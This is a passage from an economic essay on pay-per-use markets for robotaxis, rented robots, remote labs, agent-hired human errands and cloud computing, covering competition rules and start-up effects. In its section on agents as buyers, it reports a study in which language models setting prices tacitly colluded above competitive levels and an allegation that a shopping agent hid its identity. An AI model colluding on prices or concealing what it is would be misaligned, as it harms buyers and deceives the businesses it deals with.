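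Uber supplied its own data, and Krueger had earlier co-written a paper that Uber commissioned. The taxi data are mostly from 2013, before Uber had taken many customers, which should make the taxis look better. For Seattle, however, the figure in the table averages 2013 and 2014. Taxis there had passengers for 45.7 per cent of their miles in 2013 and 32.6 per cent in 2014, perhaps because Uber was taking their customers. Using only the 2013 taxi data, the UberX advantage there falls from 41 to about 21 per cent.

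The study measures how well drivers use their working time, not how fully the car is used. If a driver works 20 hours a week and has a passenger half the time, the car carries passengers for 6 per cent of the week. A driverless car could work nearly around the clock.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo does not publish its fleet size by city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's count of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles at the start of that month. That is at most about 24 rides per car per day. At that rate, if an average ride of 4.25 miles takes 15 to 20 minutes, each car carries passengers for six to eight hours a day, or 25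 to 33 per cent of the time.

The national figure is lower, at about 18 rides per car per day. This is based on Fortune's November report of more than half a million rides a week and the October fleet of 4,000 cars given in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). Lower car density in newer cities could explain part of the difference. Bloomberg counts about 2.9 Waymo cars per square kilometre in Los Angeles and 0.33 in Orlando. If the same share of cars is free in both cities, a customer in Orlando is about three times as far from the nearest free one.

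Waymo's cars also drive many empty miles. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 per cent of their miles in California had no rider, up from 41.1 per cent the quarter before. That is 0.92 empty miles per paid mile, between the 2016 study's figures for UberX and taxis in Los Angeles. The comparison is rough, because Uber's data probably leave out the drive home with the app off, while Waymo has to report every mile. Hubbard suggests that the fleet grew faster than demand, that Waymo was using cars to prepare for new areas, or that the cars were poorly distributed after a pause in freeway driving. The data can't separate these causes.

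Driving without passengers takes staff time as well as electricity. Waymo's staff helped cars remotely 161,824 times in the quarter, about four times per hundred rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the need for help grew with the distance driven even though the number of rides fell.

Regulators decide where these cars can work. In August the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion from five counties to 18, though Waymo said it would expand gradually. The company had stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Its weekly rides in California averaged about 315,000 in June and 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September. Fortune reported that on 11 November California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, and that Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides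 nationwide.

Waymo's cars all run the same software, so a fault can take them all off a road at once. Taxi drivers also make mistakes, but usually not the same one on the same day, and one driver's mistake doesn't get every taxi banned from the freeway. Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, using some of the $5 billion it has borrowed. At the current rate of 18 rides per car per day, that fleet would need about 2.5 million rides a week.

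### Robots by the month

Uber and Waymo move cars between customers many times a day, but most rented robots stay with one customer for months, an arrangement the industry calls "robot as a service" (RaaS). The customer avoids the cost of buying the robot, in line with premise 3, but other customers can't use it until the provider moves it, for example after a seasonal rush.

Sales of professional service robots, which work outside factory production lines, rose 24 per cent to almost 250,000 in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Of these, 117,500 moved goods in warehouses and similar places. Most customers still buy, but in the United States sellers of these transport robots already do business mainly through rental.

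Few robots are rented worldwide. The International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) puts the robots-as-a-service (RaaS) fleet at just over 24,500 in 2024, up 31 per cent. Firms bought more than 199,000 robots that year, so the whole rented fleet, built up over several years, equalled about 12 per cent of one year's sales.

The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports that factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, most of them arms fixed in one place. An arm that welds for two shifts a day has few spare hours, and moving it elsewhere for the third shift would be impractical.

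Some household robots are also rented by the month. China Economic Net's *Renting robots, by the month* (2026) describes a company that spends over 20,000 yuan to make each robot and rents it out for 3,000 yuan ($446) a month. The company needs about seven months of rent to recover that cost, before repairs and delivery. China Money Network's *China’s Robot Rental Market on the Rise Amid Industrial Growth* (2026) adds that the company had bookings through December, and that makers of household robots also rent them out to collect data from many homes. Part of the return may come from this data, so the rent could stay below what the service costs.

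### Dancing humanoids

In China, customers rent humanoid robots mainly by the day. At the start of 2025, after a televised performance at the Spring Festival, a humanoid cost 10,000 to 30,000 yuan a day. By October 2026, Unitree's G1, a basic model, cost around 2,000 yuan a day, according to *人形机器人日租从万元跌到千元* (2026) in the Hangzhou newspaper 每日商报. China Securities Journal's *从每天一万三，降到每天三千九！* (2026) found that one large rental platform, 擎天租, had cut its starting price for company parties from 13,300 to 3,899 yuan in ten months.

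This is what premise 5 predicts. Production rose, anyone with a robot could become a lender, and small firms with unused machines undercut one another. The G1 sells for 85,000 yuan. At 3,000 yuan a day, operator included, a lender takes in that much in 28 days of bookings, compared with 12 days at last year's rate of about 7,000 yuan. By the same calculation, a shop that wants a robot greeter every day would do better to buy one.

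The Hangzhou report counts 153,000 Chinese firms in robot rental in April 2026. By September the two leading makers, Unitree and AgiBot, had built about 38,000 robots between them, not all of them humanoids. Many of the registered firms probably have no humanoid to rent, so their number is a poor measure of the size of the trade.

Forecasts of robot rental revenue call for caution. China Money Network reports that revenue from renting robots of all kinds passed 1 billion yuan in 2025 and that forecasters expect more than 10 billion in 2026. If average rental prices fell by 70 per cent, as prices for many humanoids did, revenue could rise tenfold only if rental days rose about 33-fold.

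Robot rental prices in Europe and the United States were more than six times the Chinese level in April 2026, according to the platform's own figures. The platform attributes the gap to scarce robots, higher wages, and the costs of shipping, customs, insurance, engineers and adapting the robot's act. A similar gap in GPU rents would draw customers to the cheaper country, since they can send computing work abroad in seconds, but a low price in Hangzhou is of little help to someone who needs a robot at a wedding in Paris.

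The platform says that robots are moving from entertainment to useful work. Performances made up about 27 per cent of its orders, marketing 25 per cent and light industry 10 per cent. But a Hangzhou lender told the newspaper that customers mostly ask whether a robot can dance, pose for photographs and interact, and that few will pay for custom functions. Another lender, Ai Lin, calls the robots "basically oversized toys" in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese robots have captivated the world* (2026) because they can't operate on their own. The International Federation of Robotics finds that humanoids often need a person to control them remotely, and that the business case in industry is weak.

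A customer who rents one of these robots is therefore paying for a performance on a set date, with a crew that has to travel to it. Competition has made these rentals much cheaper but has not made the robots any better at factory work.

### Laboratories and factories at a distance

Laboratory samples are much easier to move than robots. At Emerald Cloud Lab in California, customers mail in their samples, write each step of an experiment in the company's software and receive the data online. Carnegie Mellon University announced in 2021 that it would spend $40 million on a laboratory of the same type. Such a laboratory can run different customers' samples at different times of day without moving any equipment.

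An AI model can write the steps too. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, reported an experiment in which GPT-5 directed Ginkgo's automated laboratory. The aim was to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins with the working parts of cells instead of living cells. The model proposed mixtures, and software rejected any that the machines couldn't make. Robots mixed the rest in small wells on plastic plates and measured how much protein each produced. The model used those results to plan the next round.

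Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The best mixture cut the cost of the protein by 40 per cent from the best earlier result. People still prepared and loaded the chemicals. The experiment covered only one protein and one production method, so the recipe may not work for others.

The experiment suited remote work unusually well because its instructions were text, it used tiny amounts of material and an instrument could score every result. It does not show how an open market in laboratory time would work, because OpenAI and Ginkgo were partners and did not have to shop around. Customers who do shop around face switching costs. To move an experiment from Emerald to Ginkgo, for example, someone has to rewrite it for Ginkgo's system and check that the machines there give the same result.

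Customers can share even a single plate. Suppose a plate has 384 wells and costs $400 in machine time no matter how many are used. A customer with 40 mixtures pays $10 for each, but if other customers fill the rest of the plate, the cost falls to about $1 each. They can share only if their reactions need the same temperature and time, much as two customers can share a GPU efficiently only if they use the same model.

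Factories can also work for distant customers. Xometry, an American company, prices a metal or plastic part from a digital design, then offers the job to independent machine shops. The buyer may never learn which shop made the part. Buyers and shops both depend on Xometry's marketplace, but any shop that can meet the specifications can do the job, and the buyer can measure the part to check it.

The main limit on selling physical work by use is setup time. Suppose a machinist charges $100 an hour, takes three hours to program and prepare the machine, and then needs six minutes for each part. One part costs $310, while a hundred cost $13 each. Setup is a problem here much as a cold start is for a rarely used model, and no one has cut it from minutes to seconds. Firms that need one odd part still benefit, because otherwise they would have to buy the machine.

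### Agents that hire people

Software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can also buy physical work from people. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets an agent post an errand and pay a person to do it. The site drew a lot of attention and many workers, but the number of finished jobs is hard to establish.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 public listings on 20 February, when the site had 539,000 registered workers. Some listings were for hundreds of people, and together they offered 12,049 places, or about one for every 45 workers. Workers had sent 50,953 applications. Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but the site showed no place filled for 35 of them. A requester can close a listing without hiring anyone, so "completed" does not mean that somebody did the work.

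*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) provides a second count, covering 981 listings on 31 May. RentAHuman had 980 of them, one rival site had one, and another had none. Requesters had already cancelled 531. After YeckehZaare removed advertisements and listings that asked for no work, 779 tasks remained, and 48.5 per cent of these required someone to act in the physical world.

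It is unclear how many of the requesters were software. In May the site labelled the requester as an agent or bot for 72 of the 779 tasks, about 9 per cent, and these tasks were posted under only 20 names. In February 33 per cent of listings had arrived through channels meant for programs, yet the site had labelled all of those requesters as human. Neither figure measures independent AI buyers, because people and programs can each use the channels meant for the other.

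RentAHuman reports on its home page that it has grown to more than 787,000 worker profiles, but it gives no total for completed tasks. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter earned nothing in two days on the site. The company's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, mentions work under way, including data collection for AI and robotics firms and an AI-managed laundromat. These may be real customers, but arranging a few projects is a different business from running an open market for errands.

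Buyers often ask for proof that an errand was done. They requested a photograph in 37 per cent of the 779 listed tasks, evidence of the worker's identity in 31 per cent and repeated checks in 19 per cent. Ten minutes of filming and uploading is a sizeable part of an errand priced at $25, the median in February. The proof can also reveal a worker's face or home address, which testing a rented GPU does not.

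### What resembles computing time

Physical work is most like computing time when the buyer can send the job to the machine, as with laboratory tests on mailed samples or parts made from a digital drawing. The seller can choose the machine and the hour and run non-urgent jobs at night, and an instrument can check the result. Buyers in different countries can share the same machines if they pay some postage and wait a few extra days.

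Rides in a dense city have some of the same qualities, because any car will do and an app can pass it to the next customer in minutes. But each city needs its own pool of cars, so even a firm with thousands of cars elsewhere has long empty drives when it enters a new city. Premise 2 holds for rides to the extent that customers are close together.

A warehouse robot on a monthly contract is more like a leased van than a service sold by use. Humanoid robot performances, household help and errands are ordinary contracting, even when booked through an app. The price depends on the place and the crew, somebody has to travel, and disputes depend on what happened at a particular place and time.

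Hiring a drone to spray wheat is like hiring a contractor, but farmers can lower the price by sharing the cost of bringing the drone out. If that costs $200, ten neighbours who book the same week pay $20 each, provided the wind drops for long enough to spray all their fields.

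## Who competes and who holds market power

Ten farmers who share a spraying contractor can hire a different one next year, but a company that has spent three years building its software on one cloud can't switch as easily, even though it pays by the hour. Premise 5, that competition passes the savings to buyers, holds only if there are rival sellers and customers can move between them, and metering doesn't guarantee either condition.

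Amazon has sold metered computing since 2006, and the market is now concentrated among a few large sellers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, finished a 21-month investigation of the market in July 2025. Amazon (through AWS) and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of the £10.5 billion that British customers spent on cloud services in 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025). TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft* puts Google's share at 5 to 10 per cent.

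Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. Shares of 35, 35 and 7.5 give a sum of about 2,500, the same as four sellers of equal size. The market is less concentrated worldwide, where Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, puts AWS at 28 per cent, Microsoft at 21 and Google at 14. Those shares give a sum closer to that of seven equal sellers.

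The market for open-weight models went the other way, with 90 hosts by the end of 2025.

### What the biggest seller does more cheaply

The largest economies of scale are in developing models. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $2 per million tokens to run. If one firm sells 200 trillion tokens over the model's life, the average cost is $7 per million tokens, including $5 for development. If two firms each develop such a model and each sell half as many tokens, the average cost rises to $12. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than two.

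Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the most capable general-purpose models tend towards natural monopoly for this sort of reason, while competition among less capable models should be intense. Their later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), found fierce competition among the leaders but identified two dangers. One is tipping, in which a firm gets so far ahead that its rivals can't catch up, perhaps because its own models speed up its research. The other is that a firm with a strong model could use it to dominate the businesses built on it. They add that if AI came to do most work, concentration among model makers could spread to the whole economy.

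The OpenRouter record for 2025 fits their description of the present. The lead changed hands too often for the market to have tipped, but no new maker of closed models joined the group of competitors after April.

If a model sells for only six months, the firm has to recover the billion dollars it spent on it in that time, which a small firm can't do. But short model lifespans also give the runner-up a new chance to overtake the leader twice a year.

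Open-weight models spare everyone except their makers the cost of development. In the example, a host can enter the market at a cost of $2 per million tokens and charge little more, and a maker cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. These models therefore limit what anyone can charge for the same quality. The limit extends to higher-quality models only while somebody keeps paying to develop new ones and giving them away. Alibaba can afford to do this because it also sells the computing they run on, but a firm that doesn't would find it hard to justify.

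Scale matters less in running the machines. Most of the saving from pooling comes while the pool is still small. The largest clouds pay only about 10 per cent less for a B300 than specialist clouds do.

### Borrowing, chips and spare capacity

Large firms gain a bigger advantage from borrowing cheaply than from buying chips cheaply. At the two interest rates used earlier, owning a GPU costs 28 per cent more for the firm with the worse credit. Specialist GPU clouds have partly closed this gap by borrowing against large customers' contracts. This lets them compete in building data centres, but much of their capacity is already promised to the same large companies that a small buyer might want an alternative to.

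Nvidia has a reason to help specialist clouds. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design AI chips that compete with its products, while most specialist clouds buy only from Nvidia. It has invested in CoreWeave and used its credit to back other projects. So the scarcity of chips hasn't kept newcomers out, but it has made them dependent on one supplier.

A shortage also weakens competition among existing sellers. Suppose three cloud providers have 100 GPUs each and customers need 270. If one provider doubles its price, the other two can supply only 200, so customers who need the remaining 70 must pay the doubled price or go without. If customers need only 190, the other two can serve them all, and the expensive provider loses its business. Electricity regulators check for sellers whose capacity is needed to meet demand, and call them "pivotal".

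With n sellers of equal size, each one is pivotal, meaning the market cannot do without it, once customers use more than (n − 1)/n of total capacity. That threshold is 67 per cent for three sellers and 90 per cent for ten. A provider in the earlier example needed to rent out 81 per cent of its hours to break even. At that level of use, a market needs at least six equal sellers for none of them to be pivotal. A seller with 35 per cent of the capacity becomes pivotal when use exceeds 65 per cent.

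Premises 2 and 5 are therefore in tension. Pooling is meant to leave few machines idle, but rivals can compete on price only if they have machines to spare. In spring 2026, when providers had sold out of on-demand H100s, having dozens of firms to rent from gave a small buyer little protection. High rents attract firms to build more capacity, and the surplus reported in November suggests that the protection returns, but it took most of a year.

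### What it costs to leave

Fewer than 1 per cent of British cloud customers switch provider in a year, TechRadar reports. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) blamed fees for moving data out (egress fees), incompatible interfaces, delays in sending data between clouds and a lack of staff who know more than one system. Customers may also stay because they are satisfied. They told the CMA that they value the products, and most firms on Azure stayed with one AI model even though changing models was easy. But given the obstacles to switching, satisfaction alone is unlikely to explain why so few customers switch.

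Rewriting software can cost a company that switches clouds far more than egress fees, though the fees get most of the attention. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month with one cloud and a rival offers the same service for 10 per cent less. Moving the company's 500 terabytes of data out at 5 cents a gigabyte costs $25,000. Adapting its software takes four engineers six months at $15,000 a month each, which costs $360,000. The company would take 38 and a half months to recover its money, or 36 without the egress fee.

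Data transfer fees matter more to a company that keeps its data in one cloud and rents GPUs in another. If the other cloud's GPUs are 50 cents an hour cheaper, renting them saves money as long as the job transfers less than 10 gigabytes per GPU-hour.

| Job | GPU-hours | Data moved | Saved on GPUs | Egress fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering text questions for a day on one GPU | 24 | 0.6 GB | $12 | $0.03 |
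| Training a model | 10,000 | 20,000 GB | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Labelling a video archive | 100 | 20,000 GB | $50 | $1,000 |

Text involves so little data that egress fees hardly affect token sales. This helps explain why routers and hosts multiplied in that market while general cloud customers stayed with their providers.

British customers' spending on cloud services grew by nearly 30 per cent a year after 2020. At that rate it doubles in under three years, so rivals could win half the market in that time from new work alone. But customers tend to place new work with their existing provider, because it uses the same data and staff. The European Commission took the preliminary view that AWS and Azure keep much of the extra demand that AI creates within their own ecosystems (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026).

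### Rules and promises on switching

The CMA's 2025 investigation recommended that the regulator consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on them. Instead, in March 2026, it accepted voluntary steps from both firms, listed in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). A British customer who decides to move even one service can take its data out for free over 180 days, up from 90 at AWS and 60 at Microsoft. Customers who use several clouds pay no more than cost for transfers between them. Both firms also promised direct links between their data centres and Google's, and a way for rivals to request technical information.

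AWS gives the free transfer as credits, according to The Stack. The Stack also reports that Amazon's associate general counsel, Andrew DeVore, called the talks "both productive and transparent", and that Nicky Stewart of the Open Cloud Coalition, a trade group, wanted swift action if either firm fell short. Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) presents its changes as letting customers run their work in whichever cloud they choose.

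Many of these steps copy or extend the EU's Data Act, whose switching rules took effect in September 2025. The Act ends switching fees from 2027 and bans technical, contractual and organisational obstacles to leaving, as Tech Policy Press explains. It has also led AWS to publish the formats in which customers can export their data from more than 200 services. Customers' engineers can use this information to see what they have to convert, but they still have to do the conversion.

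On 16 October 2026 the CMA said that AWS and Microsoft could do more about the remaining barriers and that it might still open a full investigation, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). The voluntary steps arrived sooner than binding rules would have. But in the example above, free transfer takes only two and a half months off the 38 and a half the company needs to recover its money, so it is unlikely to raise the switching rate much. The CMA has some hope that AI coding agents will help. If they halved the engineers' work, the company would recover its money in 18 months, a far larger improvement than any change in fees would bring.

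### Sky computing

A company could also avoid the cost of leaving a cloud by never settling in one. The Berkeley computer scientists Stoica and Shenker (2021) proposed this in *From Cloud Computing to Sky Computing*. They compared clouds to the separate computer networks that existed before the internet joined them. In a "sky", a company wouldn't need to know which clouds run its computing jobs, just as someone sending a message over the internet doesn't need to know which networks carry it.

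Sky computing needs three layers. The first lets a program run unchanged on any cloud, and widely used open-source software already does much of this. The second picks a cloud for each job based on price, speed and the customer's rules, such as keeping data inside one country. The third moves data between clouds quickly and cheaply. Stoica and Shenker expected the biggest clouds to resist, since sky computing would make them interchangeable. They hoped smaller clouds would join to gain customers, and that this would create a market large enough to matter.

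SkyPilot, which a Berkeley team including Stoica described in 2023, is a working version of the second layer. It takes a description of what a job needs, estimates the running time and cost on each cloud, including the cost of moving data, and starts the job on the best one. A related system, SkyServe, runs models on cheap interruptible machines spread over several regions and clouds, so that an interruption in one cloud does not stop the service. Its developers report average costs 43 per cent lower than with on-demand machines. Most of that saving comes from the discount on interruptible machines, which are safer to rely on when there are many places to find them.

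The direct links that AWS, Microsoft and Google are building resemble the third layer, though regulators had to press for some of the terms. Sky computing works well for jobs that need only standard software, a GPU and a modest amount of data, such as running an open-weight model. It does little for a company whose program depends on a database that only one cloud offers. During a shortage, a broker can search more clouds for a free GPU, but it can't create capacity and has to compete with other brokers for the same GPUs.

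### Owning several layers

Microsoft sells a cloud, the database and office software that companies run on it, and AI assistants inside that software. The CMA found that Microsoft charges AWS and Google much higher wholesale prices for some of its software than it charges customers of its own cloud. In a hypothetical example, a machine rents for $1.00 an hour on either cloud, and the software adds 40 cents on Microsoft's and 80 cents on a rival's. The rival would have to cut its machine price by 40 per cent to match Microsoft's total of $1.40, so it could lose customers even if it were much more efficient.

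The CMA saw no real progress on this point by March 2026, so it chose to investigate Microsoft's business software before its cloud. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published in October, would give Microsoft strategic market status in business software, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* that the CMA will also examine whether other AI providers can compete on equal terms with Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. A customer who buys tokens through an assistant built into their word processor doesn't see a list of hosts' prices.

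Owning several layers can also lower prices. Suppose that at a price of P dollars, customers buy 10 − P units of an AI service, and each unit takes $2 of computing to supply. A firm that owns both the cloud and the model earns the most by charging $6, and customers buy 4 units. If one firm owns the only cloud and another owns the only model, the cloud firm charges the model maker $6, the model maker charges customers $8, and customers buy 2 units. The price is higher because each firm adds its own margin, so a merger would help customers.

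The merger helps only because there is a monopoly at each layer. If several clouds competed, the model maker would pay about $2 for computing and charge $6 without any merger. So the argument for integration is weakest where rival clouds are available, and a regulator who wants low prices would do better to protect that competition than to approve the merger.

Companies that own several layers sometimes open them. OpenAI's models, long tied to Microsoft's cloud, are now also sold through Amazon's at the same price. Customers can choose between the two clouds, but OpenAI is still the only supplier of the models.

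### Europe's gatekeepers

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, AWS and Azure, under its Digital Markets Act, the first time it had applied the Act to cloud computing. The Act puts special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need in order to reach their customers. The Commission's reasons, given in *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, are that AWS and Azure are the two largest clouds in the EU and have led for nearly two decades, that proprietary features make them hard to leave, and that large investments in AI reinforce their position. Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply.

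The Commission had to reach this result by investigation because the Act's automatic test includes a threshold of 45 million monthly users, and clouds sell to companies whose users are hard to count. Kirkwood points out that the Act's duties also fit clouds poorly. One lets customers switch between software services offered through a cloud, and another requires continuous access to their data, but few of the others were written with clouds in mind. A further inquiry into whether the Act suits clouds is still open. Firms that break the rules can be fined up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover.

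*Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that Amazon will challenge the decision in court. When the Commission gave its preliminary view in June, AWS said this view disregarded the breadth of cloud services on offer and duplicated the Data Act. Microsoft objected that ignoring "the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini" would tilt the market, according to *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules* (Foo).

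Amazon's argument about overlap has some merit, since both laws deal with moving data. Its argument about breadth is weaker, because a long list of sellers helps a customer only if the customer can reach them. Microsoft is right that Google owns more of the layers than any other company, from the chip to the model to the search engine. However, the test under the Act is whether a cloud has an entrenched position, and Google's share of cloud spending is still well below Amazon's and Microsoft's.

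### Why firms do anything themselves

Firms also choose whether to buy a task or do it themselves. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when they could buy every task in the market. He answered that using the market has its own costs, because somebody has to find out the prices, and negotiate and write a contract for each exchange. A firm does a task itself when organising it inside costs less than the market price plus these costs.

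Miller and Drexler ask the same question about programs. Because the overhead of accounting outweighs its benefit on tiny transactions, two routines that call each other a million times a second belong together in one larger program that trades only with the outside. Card fees set a similar limit today. A fee of 30 cents plus 2.9 per cent is several times the price of a 5-cent answer, which is one reason token sellers take prepaid credit or send a monthly bill.

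Suppose a firm can do a monthly job in-house for $1,000 or buy it for $700. Finding a seller, agreeing terms and checking the result takes eight hours of an employee's time at $60 an hour, which raises the total cost of buying to $1,180, so the firm does the job itself. If a software agent cuts the eight hours to two, buying costs $820 in total and the firm buys instead. But the same agent may also be able to do the job, and if that lowers the in-house cost to $600, the firm will keep the job in-house.

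In a 1937 footnote, Coase observed that most inventions change both the cost of organising work inside a firm and the cost of using the market. The telephone, he noted, would make firms smaller only if it reduced the cost of using the market by more. The same question applies to AI agents, and nobody has yet measured which cost they change more. Agents will probably lead firms to outsource more of the work that needs a machine or data they lack, such as satellite images. For office work that a model can do directly, a firm may instead buy model tokens and drop its outside supplier.

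### Agents that do the buying

*The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, is the main economic analysis of agents as buyers. An agent can search, compare and negotiate at almost no cost, and it can state its owner's wishes in more detail than a person would bother to give. But if asking for a quote costs nothing, a buyer's agent may as well ask a thousand sellers. This causes congestion, and sellers then have to ignore most requests or charge for a reply. Sellers can also use agents to make prices harder to compare.

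Experiments on how well AI agents buy have had mixed results. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace*, in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. When the search tool showed them suitable businesses, the best models came close to the best possible result. They did worse with more businesses to choose from, whereas open markets need buyers to benefit from more choice. Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as better quality.

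That last fault is fairly easy to correct. A buyer's software can wait an hour and collect all the offers before showing them to the model. Otherwise, agents would favor the sellers with the fastest systems, who are likely to be the big ones.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents in a mock online shop that randomly varied the order, prices and labels of products. Agents favored lower prices and higher ratings, but they often concentrated their purchases on a few products and ignored the rest. Updating the model could reshuffle sellers' market shares, and small changes to a product's description could substantially increase its sales. People also choose badly, but their mistakes differ, whereas if thousands of firms let one model choose their GPU supplier, its preferences could concentrate the market even if no seller had improved its offer.

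In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each, an amount many people wouldn't bother to haggle over. Agents running on the stronger model got better prices, and the people with the weaker one did not notice. The participants were colleagues with little reason to cheat each other, but the result suggests that a firm with a weaker agent could steadily lose money to a supplier with a stronger one and attribute the loss to the market price.

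Sellers' agents could weaken competition more directly. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had models set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. The models soon settled on prices above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to cooperate. The firms had made no agreement, which is what competition law usually looks for.

This assumes buyers can use any agent they like. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that customers bring from those that a platform provides. A platform has little reason to provide an agent that tells customers when a rival is cheaper. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon's site for customers. Amazon said the agent concealed its identity, and Perplexity said Amazon wanted people to keep seeing its advertisements.

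## What pay-per-use computing has done to firms and economies

Software agents have only begun to buy things for firms, but firms have rented computing from Amazon since 2006, long enough to show how metering affects them. Premise 3 is that metering turns fixed costs into running costs, and that more firms can start as a result. Cloud computing has clearly moved the cost of many machines to providers. It is harder to show that this cost had kept new firms out, because firms choose whether to rent. If those that rent grow faster, renting may have helped them, or well-run firms may have tried the cloud sooner. Economists have therefore looked for events that made renting easier for some firms than for others.

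### Cheaper first attempts

Venture capitalists buy shares in young firms, usually over several rounds, and drop the firms that disappoint. In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) studied how these investors reacted when Amazon opened its cloud, which was useful to firms selling software over the web but of little use to firms developing drugs. Ewens and colleagues used words such as "online" and "hosting" in company descriptions to identify eight industries that stood to gain, then compared them with other industries before and after 2006. Their data cover the first funding rounds of 8,961 American start-ups from 2002 to 2010.

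In the industries that stood to gain from cloud computing, the average first funding round shrank by about 20 per cent relative to other industries. Start-ups that survived for three years or more still raised as much in total as before. The cloud let founders delay large spending until they knew whether anyone wanted the product, but it did not make a large web company cheaper to run.

Dropbox, which stores people's files online, began in 2007 on Amazon's machines and moved to its own in 2015, when it was large enough to run them more cheaply. "Nobody is running a cloud business as a charity," its vice president explained. Dropbox followed the rent-or-own rule as it grew.

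A cheaper first attempt also changes which ideas get money. Suppose that launching a product costs X and that a second round costs Y. If the launch succeeds, the firm then has a chance q of being worth V. An investor should pay for the launch only if its chance of success is at least

X/(qV − Y).

In an example from Ewens and colleagues, a successful launch leads to a second funding round, which costs $10 million and has a 40 per cent chance of producing a firm worth $100 million. A launch that costs $4 million is worth funding if it has at least a 13 per cent chance of success. If the cloud cuts that cost to $2 million, 7 per cent is enough. A founder whose launch has a 10 per cent chance of success can then raise money, although the launch will probably fail.

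The data fit this account. The number of start-ups getting their first venture funding rose from about 375 a year to over 700 in the industries that stood to gain, and from about 350 to 450 elsewhere. At the growth rate seen elsewhere, the first group would have reached about 480, some 220 fewer a year. These firms had younger and less experienced founders and were more likely to fail. Those that raised a second round had gained nearly 20 per cent more in value since the first than similar firms elsewhere, which suggests that investors were backing riskier firms with higher potential returns, not just worse ideas.

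The founders got less help, though. Investors made nearly twice as many first investments a year, without a matching rise in later ones, and took fewer seats on boards. They also shifted money towards ideas that a firm can test quickly and cheaply, so complex technologies received a smaller share.

Ewens and colleagues checked that neither the financial crisis nor the arrival of iPhone apps explained their results. They could not fully rule out other changes that favoured web companies after 2006. Their sample contains only firms that raised venture capital, which few new firms do, so it provides little evidence about new bakeries or machine shops.

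### Young factories

Jin and McElheran (2025), in *Economies Before Scale*, studied more ordinary businesses, using confidential US Census Bureau records on more than 26,000 factories a year from 2006 to 2014. These include some 41,300 yearly records of factories no more than five years old. The records separate the computers a factory owns from the data processing and other computer services it buys. Jin and McElheran compared factories in the same industry and year, adjusting for differences in workers, materials, energy and other equipment.

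Among young factories, 1 per cent more spending on computer services was associated with 0.007 per cent more sales from the same inputs. Older factories showed no such link. The average young factory spent about $20,000 a year on these services and sold $30 million of goods, so an extra $200 of services was associated with roughly $2,100 of extra sales.

A return of ten to one is hard to believe, and may arise because better-run factories bought more services. Jin and McElheran found that spending came before the gains, and most of their alternative methods gave a similar or larger effect. One method, which predicted spending from the share of data-processing firms in the factory's county, gave an estimate 57 times as large. They suggest that factories near such firms had the most to gain, but an effect that large more likely reflects something else about those counties.

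About 14.7 per cent of young factories closed each year. A factory that spent 2.7 times as much as another on computer services was 4.9 per cent less likely to close, while one that owned 2.7 times as much computer equipment was 4.6 per cent more likely to close. If those rates held for five years, 452 of 1,000 average young factories would survive, compared with 471 of 1,000 that spent 2.7 times as much on services and 434 of 1,000 that owned 2.7 times as much equipment. These differences are modest, and the estimate for services is only weakly statistically significant.

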